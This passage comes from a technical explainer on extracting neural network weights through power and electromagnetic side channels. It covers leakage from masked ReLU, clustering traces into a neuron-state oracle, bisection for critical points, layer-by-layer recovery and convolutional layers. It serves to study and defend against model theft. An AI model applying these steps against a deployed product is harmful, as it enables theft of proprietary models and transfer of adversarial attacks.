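*Leaky Nets* also proposed a fix that avoids the jump. The processor builds a mask, a word made up entirely of 0s or entirely of 1s, from the sign bit of the pre-activation. It then combines the mask with the pre-activation and keeps only the bits where the mask has a 1. The paper works through the steps for two 8-bit numbers:

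| Step | Negative input (−123) | Positive input (123) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 10000101 | 01111011 |
| Copy the sign bit into every position | 11111111 | 00000000 |
| Invert every bit to get the mask | 00000000 | 11111111 |
| Keep the bits where the mask has a 1 | 00000000 | 01111011 |

A constant-time activation function runs the same instructions whether the neuron is active or inactive, so it takes the same time in both cases. Tyvodar and colleagues built constant-time versions of ReLU and four other activation functions, and each took 108 clock cycles for every input tested.

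But the two masks differ in every bit. One has a Hamming weight of 0 and the other 8, or 32 on a processor that uses 32-bit words. If power or emission depends on the number of 1s, an attacker can tell from the trace whether the neuron is active, which the constant running time was supposed to hide.

The mask can even make the sign easier to read. As 32-bit floating-point numbers, 0.001 and −0.001 differ in a single bit, but their masks differ in all 32. The masks differ by this much however close the pre-activation is to zero. This helps an attacker, who needs to know the state of a neuron at inputs very close to its critical points.

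Maji and colleagues noticed the problem with their own fix. They recorded the power for random positive and negative inputs and applied a t-test, which compares the difference between two groups' averages with the scatter inside each group. The result exceeded the usual threshold for leakage after about 25 measurements. The averages therefore differ, but this does not guarantee that an attacker can classify individual traces, which is necessary to learn the state for one particular input.

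### Two clusters without names

Coqueret and colleagues tried to classify individual traces from a microcontroller that used the masked ReLU. They had no profiling device, so they had no traces labelled as active or inactive to train a classifier on.

Instead, they used k-means clustering, a standard method for grouping unlabelled data. A trace is a list of measurements, so it can be treated as a point with one coordinate per measurement. The algorithm starts with two provisional centres, assigns each trace to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its traces, and repeats until the groups stop changing. If the inputs are random and produce both states about equally often, the mask should separate the traces into one group for each state. The attacker can then classify a new trace by its nearer centre.

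The algorithm does not identify which group corresponds to the active state, but an attacker can find critical points without knowing this. The search needs only a state oracle, a test of whether two evaluations of a neuron were in the same state. To find a critical point of the earlier example neuron, with pre-activation 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, an attacker can start from two inputs whose traces fall into different clusters, A and B. The attacker tests their midpoint, replaces the endpoint in the same cluster with it, and repeats.

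| Input tested | Pre-activation (unknown to the attacker) | Cluster | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | A | first end |
| (1, 3) | −2 | B | second end |
| (2, 2) | 1 | A | replaces (3, 1) |
| (1.5, 2.5) | −0.5 | B | replaces (1, 3) |
| (1.75, 2.25) | 0.25 | A | replaces (2, 2) |
| (1.625, 2.375) | −0.125 | B | replaces (1.5, 2.5) |

The two ends converge to (5/3, 7/3), where the pre-activation is zero. Swapping the names A and B would not change any of the steps. The attacker must find out which cluster is active before moving on to the next layer, but can do this later for the whole layer at once.

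The search doesn't use the network's outputs, so it works equally well whether the network returns scores, labels or nothing. It also needs much less from the trace than reading the weights directly would. Qaiss and colleagues distinguish the two approaches by their targets, explaining that the oracle targets the states of ReLU neurons, while correlation power analysis would try to extract the weights themselves.

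### How often the oracle is right

In the 2026 journal version of their paper, Coqueret and colleagues report a test of clustering on 10,000 electromagnetic traces and 12 neurons. Clustering correctly identified whether a neuron was active from a single trace 85.9% of the time on average. The team used the true states only to score the result. An earlier version of the paper reported an average success rate of 100%, so accounts of this attack may differ depending on which version they cite.

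Guessing would be right half the time, so 85.9% is clear evidence of a leak. An attacker can improve on it by running the same input several times and taking a majority vote. If each trace is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority of an odd number n of traces is right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of correct traces and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n they are. With seven traces, at least four have to be right. For exactly four, the probability is 35 × 0.859⁴ × 0.141³, or about 5.3%. The other cases follow in the same way:

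| Correct traces out of 7 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 7 | 34.5% |
| 6 | 39.7% |
| 5 | 19.5% |
| 4 | 5.3% |
| Majority correct | 99.0% |

With 13 traces, the majority is right slightly more than 99.9% of the time. Both results agree with the figures in the paper.

The formula depends on the errors being independent, which is plausible if they come from random noise in the recording. If some errors recur, for example because one neuron's two clusters overlap or some inputs always produce an unusual trace, the formula would be too optimistic, since repeating the measurement would mostly repeat the mistake. An average over 12 neurons doesn't show whether this happens.

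### Why a few errors do so much damage

Finding one critical point in this attack takes about 40 calls to the oracle, and one wrong answer can spoil the search. If each call is right with probability 0.859, only about 0.2% of searches (0.859⁴⁰) would finish without an error.

| Traces per call | Calls answered correctly | Searches with no error | Traces per critical point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.9% | 0.2% | 40 |
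| 7 | 99.0% | 68% | 280 |
| 13 | 99.9% | 96% | 520 |

Even an oracle that is right 99 times in 100 makes at least one error in about a third of the searches.

An early error by the oracle shifts the result of the search more than a late one. Suppose the oracle wrongly puts the first midpoint above, (2, 2), in cluster B. The point then replaces (1, 3), so both ends of the search are on the active side. Every later answer is correct but moves the other end towards (2, 2), and the search finishes there, where the pre-activation is 1 instead of 0. An error at the twentieth halving would shift the result by only about a millionth of the original distance between the two ends. Some of the failed searches therefore end very close to a critical point.

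Even the 13-trace vote leaves many bad points if a neuron has many inputs. A neuron with 3,072 inputs, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture, needs about 3,072 critical points, and roughly 120 of them would come from searches with an error. Coqueret and colleagues warn that such points can distort the estimated weights or make the equations unsolvable. They suggest collecting extra points and solving for the weights on many subsets, so that the attacker can discard points that are inconsistent with the rest. They have not tested this, and they also leave better clustering and cleaner recordings to future work.

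### What the measurement leaves out

The researchers made the ReLU easy to find by adding a trigger, a signal from the device that marks when the operation starts, so all the recordings lined up. An attacker with an ordinary product would have to find the right moment in a much longer trace. That may be feasible, since Mohammadi and colleagues describe work in which ReLU appeared as sharp spikes, distinct from other operations. But identifying a layer of ReLUs is easier than lining up one neuron's evaluation across thousands of recordings, and any misalignment would probably lower the 85.9%.

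The team also switched off compiler optimization. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and its settings can change how the chip computes a ReLU. Tyvodar and colleagues found that an ordinary "if positive, keep it, otherwise zero" became a constant-time sequence in their optimized build, without an explicit mask in the source code. They consider unoptimized debug builds unsuitable for protected code. Their measurements cover only timing, so they don't show whether optimization would weaken or strengthen the power or emission leak. The 85.9% may not carry over to the optimized software a manufacturer would normally ship.

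The biggest gap is that the complete extractions did not use states read from real traces with the measured error rate. Coqueret and colleagues instead assumed a perfect oracle that always gives the correct state from one trace. The 88.4% agreement for the shortened MobileNet is therefore an upper bound for their method, and they present it as one.

They argue that the assumption is not restrictive because an attacker who needs N traces per answer can simply run the network N times as often. The argument is reasonable for small networks. The shortened MobileNet took about 400,000 queries, which would take 11 hours at ten runs per second, or six days with a vote over 13 traces per query. Their largest fully connected network took about 67 million queries, and the same vote would raise the time from 78 days to almost three years. About one answer in a thousand would still be wrong after the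 vote, so the attack would also need a way to handle bad points.

### Parallel hardware

Graphics processors and dedicated AI chips compute many neurons at once. If two neurons pass through masked ReLUs at the same moment on 32-bit hardware, their masks contain 0, 32 or 64 ones in total. An attacker who measures 32 can tell that one neuron is active, but not which one. With more neurons, the attacker might still see that a neuron has switched, but would again have to work out which one.

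For this reason, Maji and colleagues expected their method to be hard to apply to such hardware. Parallelism also makes it harder to read weights. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) reports that an attack on a highly parallel accelerator was already more complicated for a filter with only two channels. Coqueret and colleagues leave an oracle for parallel chips as an open problem. They mention a time-to-digital converter, a circuit that can sense small voltage changes from inside the chip, as one option.

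### Other activation functions and other signals

Coqueret and colleagues expect the search for critical points to work with any activation function for which the attacker can build a suitable oracle, not just ReLU. ReLU6, a variant that caps the output at 6, has three states instead of two: zero, rising and capped. An oracle that could separate all three would let the attacker learn a weight's exact value, whereas with ReLU the attacker could learn only its ratio to the others. The example neuron leaves zero at (1, 1) and reaches the cap at (4, 1), so raising x₁ by 3 raises the pre-activation by 6, and the first weight must be exactly 2.

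Smooth functions such as tanh have no bend at zero, but their running time can reveal more than the sign of the input. Maji and colleagues found that running time varied with the input in ordinary implementations of tanh and the similar sigmoid function, and they expected this to let an attacker recover the missing scale as well. The constant-time versions from Tyvodar and colleagues remove this timing signal.

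An attacker may not need a probe, because software can read the energy use of Intel processors through an interface called RAPL. Sanjaya and colleagues describe an attack by Zhang and colleagues that used RAPL, in which positive and negative inputs to ReLU produced separable distributions of energy readings. The readings are coarse, so the attacker repeats each operation many times. The attacker then looks for pairs of inputs between which only one neuron changes state, which locates that neuron's switching point. According to Coqueret and colleagues, this attack recovered LeNet-5 but also needed the network's scores.

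Fault injection, which means deliberately disturbing a chip while it computes, could in principle also reveal whether a neuron is active. Forcing a neuron's output to zero changes nothing if the neuron was already inactive, but may change the network's output if it was active. Coqueret and colleagues suggest fault injection as a possible approach for parallel hardware but have not measured how well it works. An attacker who sees only hard labels would often miss the change, because removing one active neuron rarely alters the predicted class. Max pooling could also hide the change, as it hides critical points.

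## From neuron states to weights, one layer at a time

A state oracle gives only yes-or-no answers, while a weight is a number with many digits. Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues (2024), in *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*, the first version of the paper behind the clustering experiment above, get from one to the other by treating each layer as a small network of its own. Every ReLU leaks its neuron's state, so the attacker can cut the network at its activation functions and finish one layer before starting the next. For each hidden layer, the attacker:

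1. tries random inputs until two of them put the target neuron in different states
2. bisects between the two to find a critical point
3. repeats this until there are enough critical points to solve for the neuron's signature
4. does the same for the other neurons in the layer, then works out the signs
5. uses the recovered layer to compute the inputs of the next one, and starts again there.

The output layer has no ReLU and needs a different method.

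### Finding the hyperplane

Each step of the search halves the distance between the two inputs. If they start a distance L₀ apart, the attacker needs about log₂(L₀/Δ) steps to bring them within Δ of each other. Going from 100 to 10⁻¹⁰, for example, takes 40 halvings. Each step requires one run of the network on the new midpoint, or several if the attacker takes a vote over repeated traces.

The attacker can choose only the inputs to the whole network, even when the target neuron is in the fifth layer. The search still works because the neuron's pre-activation changes continuously as the network's input moves along a straight line. If it is positive at one end and negative at the other, it is zero somewhere in between. The attacker then runs the input at that point through the recovered layers to compute the values the target neuron received. The neuron's border is flat in the space of those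 values.

Every critical point gives one linear equation. For a neuron with n inputs, the attacker sets the first weight to 1 and solves for the other n − 1 weights and the bias, so n points can be enough. If the first weight is zero, the attacker has to set a different weight to 1. The earlier example neuron has weights (2, −1) and bias −1, and two of its critical points are (0.5, 0) and (1, 1). With s as the unknown second weight and b as the unknown bias, these points give 0.5 + b = 0 and 1 + s + b = 0. The attacker recovers the weights (1, −0.5) and the bias −0.5, which are half the true values.

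In practice every critical point the search finds is slightly off, so it helps to collect more than the minimum and use the least-squares solution, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. Suppose the search adds the point (1.52, 2), when the true critical point is (1.5, 2). No values of s and b satisfy all three equations. Least squares gives s = −0.51 and b ≈ −0.497, which leaves an error of at most 0.007 in each equation. These leftover errors, called residuals, also help find the sign.

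Extra points help only if they add new information. If the second input were 0 at every critical point, every equation would multiply s by 0, and s could have any value. The system must be full rank, meaning that it has only one solution. In deeper layers, about half of a neuron's inputs are zero at any one point, so the attacker needs points with different patterns of zeros. The oracle identifies which neuron each point belongs to, so the attacker can put all of a neuron's points into one system instead of merging incomplete signatures, as query-only attackers must.

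### One choice of sign per layer

Setting the first weight to 1 was arbitrary. Setting it to −1 instead gives weights (−1, 0.5) and bias 0.5, which describe the same line but swap its active and inactive sides.

| Input | Original output | Copy with the right sign | Copy with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Doubling the next layer's weight compensates for the halved output in the third column, but no choice of weight can correct the outputs in the last column.

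A layer of 512 neurons has 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible combinations of signs. The oracle eliminates nearly all of them because it can compare two different neurons as well as two inputs. All the neurons normally run through the same ReLU code, so traces of active neurons should fall into the same cluster even when they come from different neurons. For each neuron, the attacker takes an input on the positive side of the provisional signature and flips the signature if the trace falls in cluster B rather than cluster A. The positive sides of all the signatures then correspond to cluster A, and the attacker only has to determine whether A means active or inactive to know the signs for the whole layer.

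To find out, the attacker tries both answers while recovering the first neuron of the next layer. Suppose the layer has two neurons, and the next neuron adds their outputs u and v and subtracts 3. Here are three of its critical points, leaving aside the scale of the signatures:

| Pre-activations in the recovered layer | (u, v) if A means active | (u, v) if A means inactive |
|---|---|---|
| (−5, 3) | (0, 3) | (5, 0) |
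| (3, −2) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |

The points in the middle column all lie on the line u + v − 3 = 0, so the least-squares residual is zero. The points in the last column do not lie on one line, because u + s·v + b = 0 would require b = −5 for the point (5, 0) and b = 0 for the point (0, 0). The attacker therefore keeps the assumption with the smaller residual. The test needs no extra queries, because recovering the next layer requires these critical points anyway.

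Coqueret and colleagues report that comparing neurons in this way gave the correct sign 99.7% of the time from a single trace. At that rate, a layer of 512 neurons would have one or two wrong signs, so an attacker would want to check each neuron on several inputs, and the searches for critical points should already have produced plenty of traces. Finding signs from labels alone takes much more evidence. When Ito and colleagues tested the older boundary walk with 50 dual points per neuron, it got only 337 of 510 signs right, even though they gave it exact information from inside the network.

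The residual test needs a later layer with ReLUs, so it cannot determine the sign of the last hidden layer. But if the whole network uses the same ReLU code and cluster A means active in one layer, it should mean active in the others too.

### Neurons that upset the search

The search begins with two inputs that put the neuron in different states. If the neuron is active half the time, a random pair works about half the time. If it is active for only one random input in 10,000, the attacker can expect to try about 10,000 inputs before finding such a pair.

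An always-off neuron is the easiest case, because the attacker sets its output to zero and does not look for its weights. This introduces no error if the neuron never becomes active. But the attacker judges this from random inputs, and a neuron that is inactive for random noise may be active for some photographs. Ito and colleagues face a similar problem in their query-only attack. They leave out neurons that are active for at most 1% of random inputs, and mention this as a possible reason why their copies sometimes disagree with the originals.

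Always-on neurons need more work. The solution here is to fold the neuron into the next layer. Take the earlier example, whose output is e = 0.1a + 0.1b + 10. Its ReLU never changes anything, so the attacker can ignore it. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has the pre-activation c − 2e + 15, where c is the output of another neuron in e's layer. Substituting for e gives

c − 2(0.1a + 0.1b + 10) + 15 = c − 0.2a − 0.2b − 5.

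The attacker can compute a, b and c from the parts already recovered, so the usual least-squares method gives the coefficients on the right. It needs more critical points than usual because the equation now contains the inputs of two layers. The two coefficients of −0.2 show that a and b have equal weights in the always-on neuron.

The constant −5 combines the biases of both neurons, 10 and 15. A single critical point of the always-on neuron would separate them. If no such point exists, the attacker can keep the combined constant without loss, because the always-on neuron is then linear for every input. Ito and colleagues use much the same trick in their cross-layer extraction.

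Coqueret and colleagues also describe input-off neurons, which change state but have an input that is almost always zero. That input's weight drops out of nearly every equation, so collecting enough useful points can take up to ten times as many queries as for an ordinary neuron. Input-off neurons were the most common special case in the fully connected network they examined.

Ito and colleagues explain why ignoring a weight can matter even when its input is nearly always zero. They describe weights for which the previous neuron is never active on the target neuron's border, although both neurons can be active together further away from it. Such a weight affects the network's output but never appears in an equation from the target neuron's own critical points. Like Coqueret and colleagues, they recover it through the next layer. With a side channel, the attacker can use the oracle to find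 which inputs make the input-off neuron active. In the next layer's equations, the attacker replaces that neuron's output with its linear formula for those inputs and with zero for the rest.

The attacker can recognize a special-case neuron because it takes unusually many queries. To tell whether it is stuck on or off, they compare its trace with that of a neuron in the previous layer, whose state they can already calculate. Special cases can also occur in the first layer if the product restricts its inputs. If it accepted only pixel values from 0 to 255, for example, the always-on neuron above would be stuck there too. Coqueret and colleagues rule out special cases in the first layer because the attacker controls its inputs, but this assumes that the attacker can send any numbers.

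### The last layer

The output layer computes one score per class and does not apply a ReLU, so its neurons have no states to detect and no critical points. Coqueret and colleagues train this layer instead, using the random inputs from the earlier searches and the labels the original network gave them. They adjust the final weights until the copy predicts similar labels.

In their shortened MobileNet, this step caused most of the loss of fidelity. When they attached the original model's last layer to the recovered hidden layers, agreement rose from 88.4% to 99.56%.

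The trained weights in the last layer can be far from the true ones, with errors of 4 or more in every network copied from labels. Labels do not determine the scale of the scores or any shift common to all of them, so two last layers can have very different weights and still predict the same classes. Fidelity is therefore a more useful measure here than weight error.

The output layer is easier to recover when a two-class network has a single output. The label changes where w·h + b crosses zero, where h is the last hidden layer's outputs and w and b are the output neuron's weights and bias. The attacker can therefore use the decision boundary as the neuron's hyperplane and solve for w and b directly. Chen and colleagues did this in their query-only attack on a network with 1,024 inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and one output (1024-2-2-1). Their copy had 100% fidelity, compared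 with 99.5% for the side-channel attack, which used the more general training method.

With ten classes, the boundary between classes i and j gives the equation

(wᵢ − wⱼ)·h + bᵢ − bⱼ = 0,

which contains only differences between the two classes' weights and biases. The equations may not have a unique solution. Canales-Martínez and Santos (2025), in *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, get around this by fixing some of the unknowns, according to Coqueret and colleagues, who say that the resulting copy has perfect fidelity even though its last layer is not an exact copy. They suggest adding the method to their own attack. It looks like a good replacement for the training step, although they note that nobody has studied how well such copies work for making adversarial examples. Another option is a 2023 attack by the same four researchers, which recovers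 the scores through a side channel, but it requires a profiling device.

### How errors grow from layer to layer

Bisection stops a small distance from the true hyperplane, so the recovered weights are slightly wrong. The attacker uses these weights to compute the next layer's inputs, so those are slightly wrong too. Coqueret and colleagues measured the effect in a network with 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 256 neurons, one of 64 and ten outputs, using 64-bit numbers. They also simulated an attack in which the weights of all the earlier layers were exact.

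| Layer | Largest weight error | Largest weight error if earlier layers were exact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹² | 3.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 2 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 4 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Output | 4.3 | 4.0 |

The error grows by a factor of 9 to 20 with each hidden layer. When the earlier layers are exact, the error hardly changes with depth, so deeper neurons are not inherently harder to measure. The output layer's error is about the same either way because it comes from the training step.

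An error of a hundred-millionth is harmless, but errors start much larger with 32-bit numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, compared with about 16 for a 64-bit one, so the search runs out of new midpoints sooner. In the 32-bit MobileNet, the largest error grew from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden layer. Query-only attacks have the same problem. Coqueret and colleagues suggest recomputing the weights at higher precision but leave this for future work.

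They consider quantized networks the most important case still to study. These networks use low-precision numbers, such as 8-bit integers, which would stop the bisection earlier but also leave fewer possible values for each weight. Maji and colleagues' timing attack recovered small-integer weights exactly, though only in a shallow network.

### Results on fully connected networks

Coqueret and colleagues copied three fully connected classifiers using labels and an oracle they assumed was perfect. The last column of the table gives the number of queries divided by the number of weights and biases.

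| Network | Parameters | Number format | Queries | Largest error in hidden layers | Fidelity | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024-2-2-1 | 2,059 | 64-bit | 142,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.5% | 69 |
| 3072-256-256-256-64-10 | 935,370 | 64-bit | 77 million | 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 97.2% | 82 |
| 3072-512-256-64-10 | 1,721,802 | 32-bit | 67 million | 4.9 | 93.2% | 39 |

The two larger networks classify CIFAR-10 pictures, and their copies disagreed with the originals on about 280 and 680 of the 10,000 test images. These networks are benchmarks rather than products worth stealing. Fully connected networks classify photographs poorly, and the 935,370-parameter one that Carlini and colleagues trained was right only 52% of the time.

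The maximum error of 4.9 in the largest network means that at least one hidden weight is badly wrong. There may be only one, and the fidelity of 93.2% suggests that most of the network is accurate. But the test with the true last layer used the MobileNet, so it doesn't show that the last layer caused all of the lost fidelity in the largest network.

The copies could also be used to prepare further attacks. Coqueret and colleagues used three standard methods to make adversarial examples on the copies of the two larger networks. With two of the methods, 97% to 99% of the examples also worked on the original. The rate was about 90% for the Carlini–Wagner method, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label. Its examples lie close to the copy's decision boundary, so a small difference between that boundary and the original's is probably enough to make some of them fail.

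The method uses about as many oracle queries per parameter as expected. Each unknown weight or bias needs roughly one critical point, and each critical point takes about 40 queries. The 32-bit network matches this almost exactly. The 64-bit networks need more queries, probably in part because the search can halve its interval more times before it runs out of digits. If every query required a vote over 13 traces, 39 queries per parameter would become about 500.

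Even so, the cost is far below that of attacks that use only labels:

| Attack | Network | Queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coqueret and colleagues, states and labels | 1024-2-2-1 | 142,000 | 69 |
| Chen and colleagues, labels | 1024-2-2-1 | 5.9 million | 2,900 |
| Ito and colleagues, labels | 784-16-16-16-16-10 | 5.3 billion | 390,000 |
| Ito and colleagues, labels | 784-16-16-16-16-16-16-10 | 106 billion | 7.5 million |

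Only the top two rows compare attacks on the same architecture, and there the side channel reduced the number of queries by a factor of 41. The other two rows show how depth affects a query-only attack. Adding two layers of 16 neurons increased the number of parameters by only 4%, but Ito and colleagues collected 20 times as many dual points for the deeper network, which took nearly all the queries. The side-channel attack needed about as many queries per parameter for four hidden layers as for two, because the attacker can aim each search at a particular neuron.

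The 935,370-parameter network is harder to compare because Carlini and colleagues did not recover its last layer, so there is no fidelity or total query count for their attack. Their largest error in the hidden layers was about 4 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 390 times that of the side-channel attack, even though they assumed that all the earlier layers were exact. Under the same assumption, the side-channel attack's errors are about a million times smaller than theirs. Carlini and colleagues have since run their attack from start to finish using only labels, but Ito and colleagues point out that the target was an artificial network with 32 inputs and specially constructed weights, which make the signs easier to find.

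If the attacker can see exact scores, the side channel offers less of an advantage. Coqueret and colleagues simulated their method on six small networks that earlier score-based attacks had targeted, using the scores to recover the last layer. Their method recovered more accurate weights on all six networks but needed fewer queries on only four, all of which had at least two hidden layers. On the 784-128-1 network, it needed 6.4 million queries, compared with 3 million for the 2020 attack. With exact scores, an attacker who finds one critical point for a neuron can measure all of that neuron's weights there, using a few queries per weight. With the side-channel oracle, each critical point gives only one equation, and the attacker needs hundreds of them for every neuron in that network.

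## How convolution, batch normalization and pooling change the recovery

The layer-by-layer attack requires the state of each neuron in a hidden layer and a pre-activation that is a linear function of values the attacker can compute. Convolution and batch normalization are both linear, so the attack works equally well on convolutional and fully connected layers. The main difference is that a convolutional layer has far fewer unknowns.

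### A huge matrix with few weights

Coqueret and colleagues treat a convolution as a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat. The first layer of their shortened MobileNet takes a 32 × 32 colour image, or 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers, and outputs 12 channels of 16 × 16, also 3,072 numbers. A fully connected layer of this shape would have 3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 weights. The convolution has 12 filters of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights each, or 324 in total.

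*Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021) describes how to arrange such a matrix in blocks, one for each pair of input and output channels. This layer has 36 blocks of 256 rows and 1,024 columns, and each block contains only nine different weights. If the filter moved one pixel at a time, the weights would repeat along diagonals, which defines a Toeplitz matrix. Here the filter moves two pixels at a time, so the matrix lacks the rows for the positions in between. At most 79,524 of its entries, or 0.8%, are nonzero.

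*On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (2020) notes that the size of the matrix depends on the size of the input. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the same 12 filters would correspond to a matrix with about 23 billion entries, but the attacker would still have only 324 weights to find.

A critical point of one neuron gives the equation

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₇x₂₇ + b = 0,

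where the x values are the 27 numbers in that neuron's receptive field. The signature ignores the common factor, so 27 critical points can be enough for the weights and bias together. A fully connected neuron looking at the same picture would need 3,072.

| | Fully connected layer | Convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs per neuron | 3,072 | 27 |
| Signatures to find | 3,072 | 12 |
| Critical points per signature | 3,072 | 27 |
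| Critical points for the layer | 9,437,184 | 324 |
| Queries, at 40 per critical point | about 377 million | about 13,000 |

Each filter runs at 256 positions, and a critical point at any of them gives an equation for the same weights and bias. For example, a filter with weights (2, −1) and bias −1 that slides along three inputs has two neurons, which compute 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 and 2x₂ − x₃ − 1. The input (1, 1, 5) is a critical point of the first neuron and gives w₁ + w₂ + b = 0. The input (9, 0.5, 0) is a critical point of the second and gives 0.5w₁ + b = 0. One critical point from each neuron is therefore enough to find the signature (1, −0.5, −0.5).

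The extra positions also help with filters that are rarely active. Suppose a filter is active at one position in 10,000 for random inputs. One run of the network evaluates the filter at all 256 positions, so if the positions are roughly independent, an attacker who checks all of them would need only about 40 inputs to see the filter switch on, instead of the 10,000 needed when checking one position per input.

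### Borders and scale

Where the filter extends past the edge of the picture, the software fills the gap with zeros, called padding. In this layer, that happens only along the top and left edges, because the filter's two-pixel steps never take it past the bottom or right edge. Of the 256 filter positions, 225 cover a full patch of the picture, 30 lack one row or column, and the top-left corner position lacks one of each. The neurons at those 30 positions therefore use only 18 of the 27 weights, and the corner neuron uses 12.

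Zero padding causes no problem for the recovery if the attacker puts zeros in the right places in the equations or uses only positions away from the edges. A wrong guess about the padding or the step size would put the wrong pixels into the equations. The equations would then usually have no common solution, and a least-squares fit would leave large residuals, so an attacker could try the few plausible settings and keep the one that fits.

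In a fully connected layer, the attacker can scale each neuron by its own positive factor, because the next layer has a separate weight for each neuron and can compensate. A convolution in the next layer applies the same weight to a channel at different positions, so it can compensate only for a factor that the whole channel shares. The attacker ensures that the factor is shared by solving for each filter once, using equations from all its positions. The layer then has 12 unknown factors and 12 unknown signs, one of each per filter, instead of 3,072 of each.

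### Depthwise and pointwise layers

The other ten convolutional layers in the shortened MobileNet form five pairs, each a depthwise layer followed by a pointwise layer. The first pair turns 12 channels into 8. Its 12 depthwise filters have 9 weights each and its 8 pointwise filters have 12 each, so the attacker needs at least 108 + 96 = 204 critical points. A standard 3 × 3 convolution from 12 channels to 8 would need 864.

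The attacker can recover the two layers separately because each has its own ReLU. Without a ReLU after the depthwise layer, the pair would act as a single linear step, and the attacker could recover only the product of the two sets of weights from the states. That product would be enough for a working copy, but solving for it directly would again require 864 critical points.

A pointwise layer is a small fully connected layer that the network applies at every position. The methods for fully connected layers work on it unchanged, and the attacker also has many positions to choose from.

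Dead channels, which are zero for every input, hinder the recovery of depthwise filters more than pointwise ones because a depthwise filter takes input from only one channel. If one of a pointwise filter's 12 channels is dead, the attacker loses only one of its 12 weights. When a depthwise filter's channel is dead, its pre-activation always equals its bias, so the neuron never changes state and has no critical points, and the attacker can't recover any of the filter's nine weights.

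The missing weights do not affect the copy, because they only multiply zeros. A negative bias makes the filter's output zero too, so the attacker can delete the channel. A positive bias, say 0.3, makes the output 0.3 at every position. In a pointwise filter with a weight of 2 for that channel, this adds 0.6 to every pre-activation, and the bias the attacker solves for includes the 0.6. As with always-off neurons, a channel may look dead on random inputs when it is not.

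A channel that is always on takes more work to recover. The earlier solution was to fold such a neuron into the next layer. If a depthwise channel is always on, each pointwise neuron in the next layer gets nine unknown weights for that channel instead of one, so a filter with 12 weights becomes one with 20. Folding an always-on pointwise filter with 12 inputs into a depthwise filter that reads it at nine positions produces even more unknowns, 9 × 12 = 108 coefficients. These are all products of 21 numbers, so a method that uses this structure could work with fewer critical points.

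### Batch normalization disappears into the weights

In this network, batch normalization comes between every convolution and its ReLU. If z is the convolution's output for one channel, the ReLU receives

γ(z − μ)/σ + β,

where μ is the stored mean, σ is the stored spread (including a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), and γ and β are the learned multiplier and shift. The convolutions here have no bias of their own, so z = w·x. Substituting this and collecting the terms gives

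(γ/σ)w·x + (β − γμ/σ).

A neuron followed by batch normalization is equivalent to an ordinary neuron with weights w′ = (γ/σ)w and bias b′ = β − γμ/σ. Its state is the sign of w′·x + b′, so the critical points give the signature of w′ and b′. Coqueret and colleagues merge batch normalization into the neuron this way, so they don't need a separate attack on it.

The original parameters are impossible to separate from the states. All four of these combinations produce x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5:

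| Filter weights | μ | σ | γ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (4, −2) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (−2, 1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

In the last row, even the signs of the filter weights differ, because a negative γ reverses them. The four networks have the same states and outputs for every input, so someone who wants a copy that makes the same predictions doesn't need to recover anything more. Software that prepares networks for small devices often does the same merge to save time, and the chip then no longer stores the original parameters.

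Some designs put batch normalization after the ReLU instead, where it would merge into the next layer's weights and bias. An attacker would then need to account for neurons at the edge having a slightly different effective bias from those in the middle, because the padding zeros do not receive the shift β.

### Pooling after the ReLU

Pooling has no weights, so the attacker only needs to calculate its output. This is easy if pooling comes after the ReLU, because the attacker has already recovered the layer's weights and can compute every ReLU output for any input. They can then take the average or maximum and use it as the input to the next layer. The masking that hinders query-only attacks doesn't occur here.

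Chen and colleagues write max pooling as multiplication by a matrix of 0s and 1s. Each row has a single 1, which picks out the largest value in one window. The matrix changes with the input, but an attacker who knows the weights can find the largest value in every window and construct the matrix. The unknown scale does not change which value is largest, because all the values in a window come from the same channel and share the same positive factor.

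Small errors in the recovered weights cause only small errors after max pooling. Suppose the two largest outputs in a window are 3.000 and 2.999. A small error in the copy might reverse their order, but the pooled value would be wrong by only about 0.001.

### Pooling before the ReLU

Max pooling gives the same result before or after the ReLU, because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. A programmer might pool first to reduce the number of ReLUs per 2 × 2 window from four to one. The network's outputs stay the same, but the trace then shows one ReLU state per window. Coqueret and colleagues did not test this arrangement, so what follows is derived from the definitions.

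Let z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₄ be the four pre-activations in a window. The ReLU receives the largest of them. If the trace shows an inactive state, all four are negative. If it shows an active state, at least one is positive, but the attacker can't tell which. The search for a critical point still works, because the maximum changes continuously as the input moves. Where the search ends, the winning pre-activation is zero and, barring a tie, the other three are negative:

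w·xₖ + b = 0 for the winning patch xₖ, and w·xⱼ + b < 0 for the rest.

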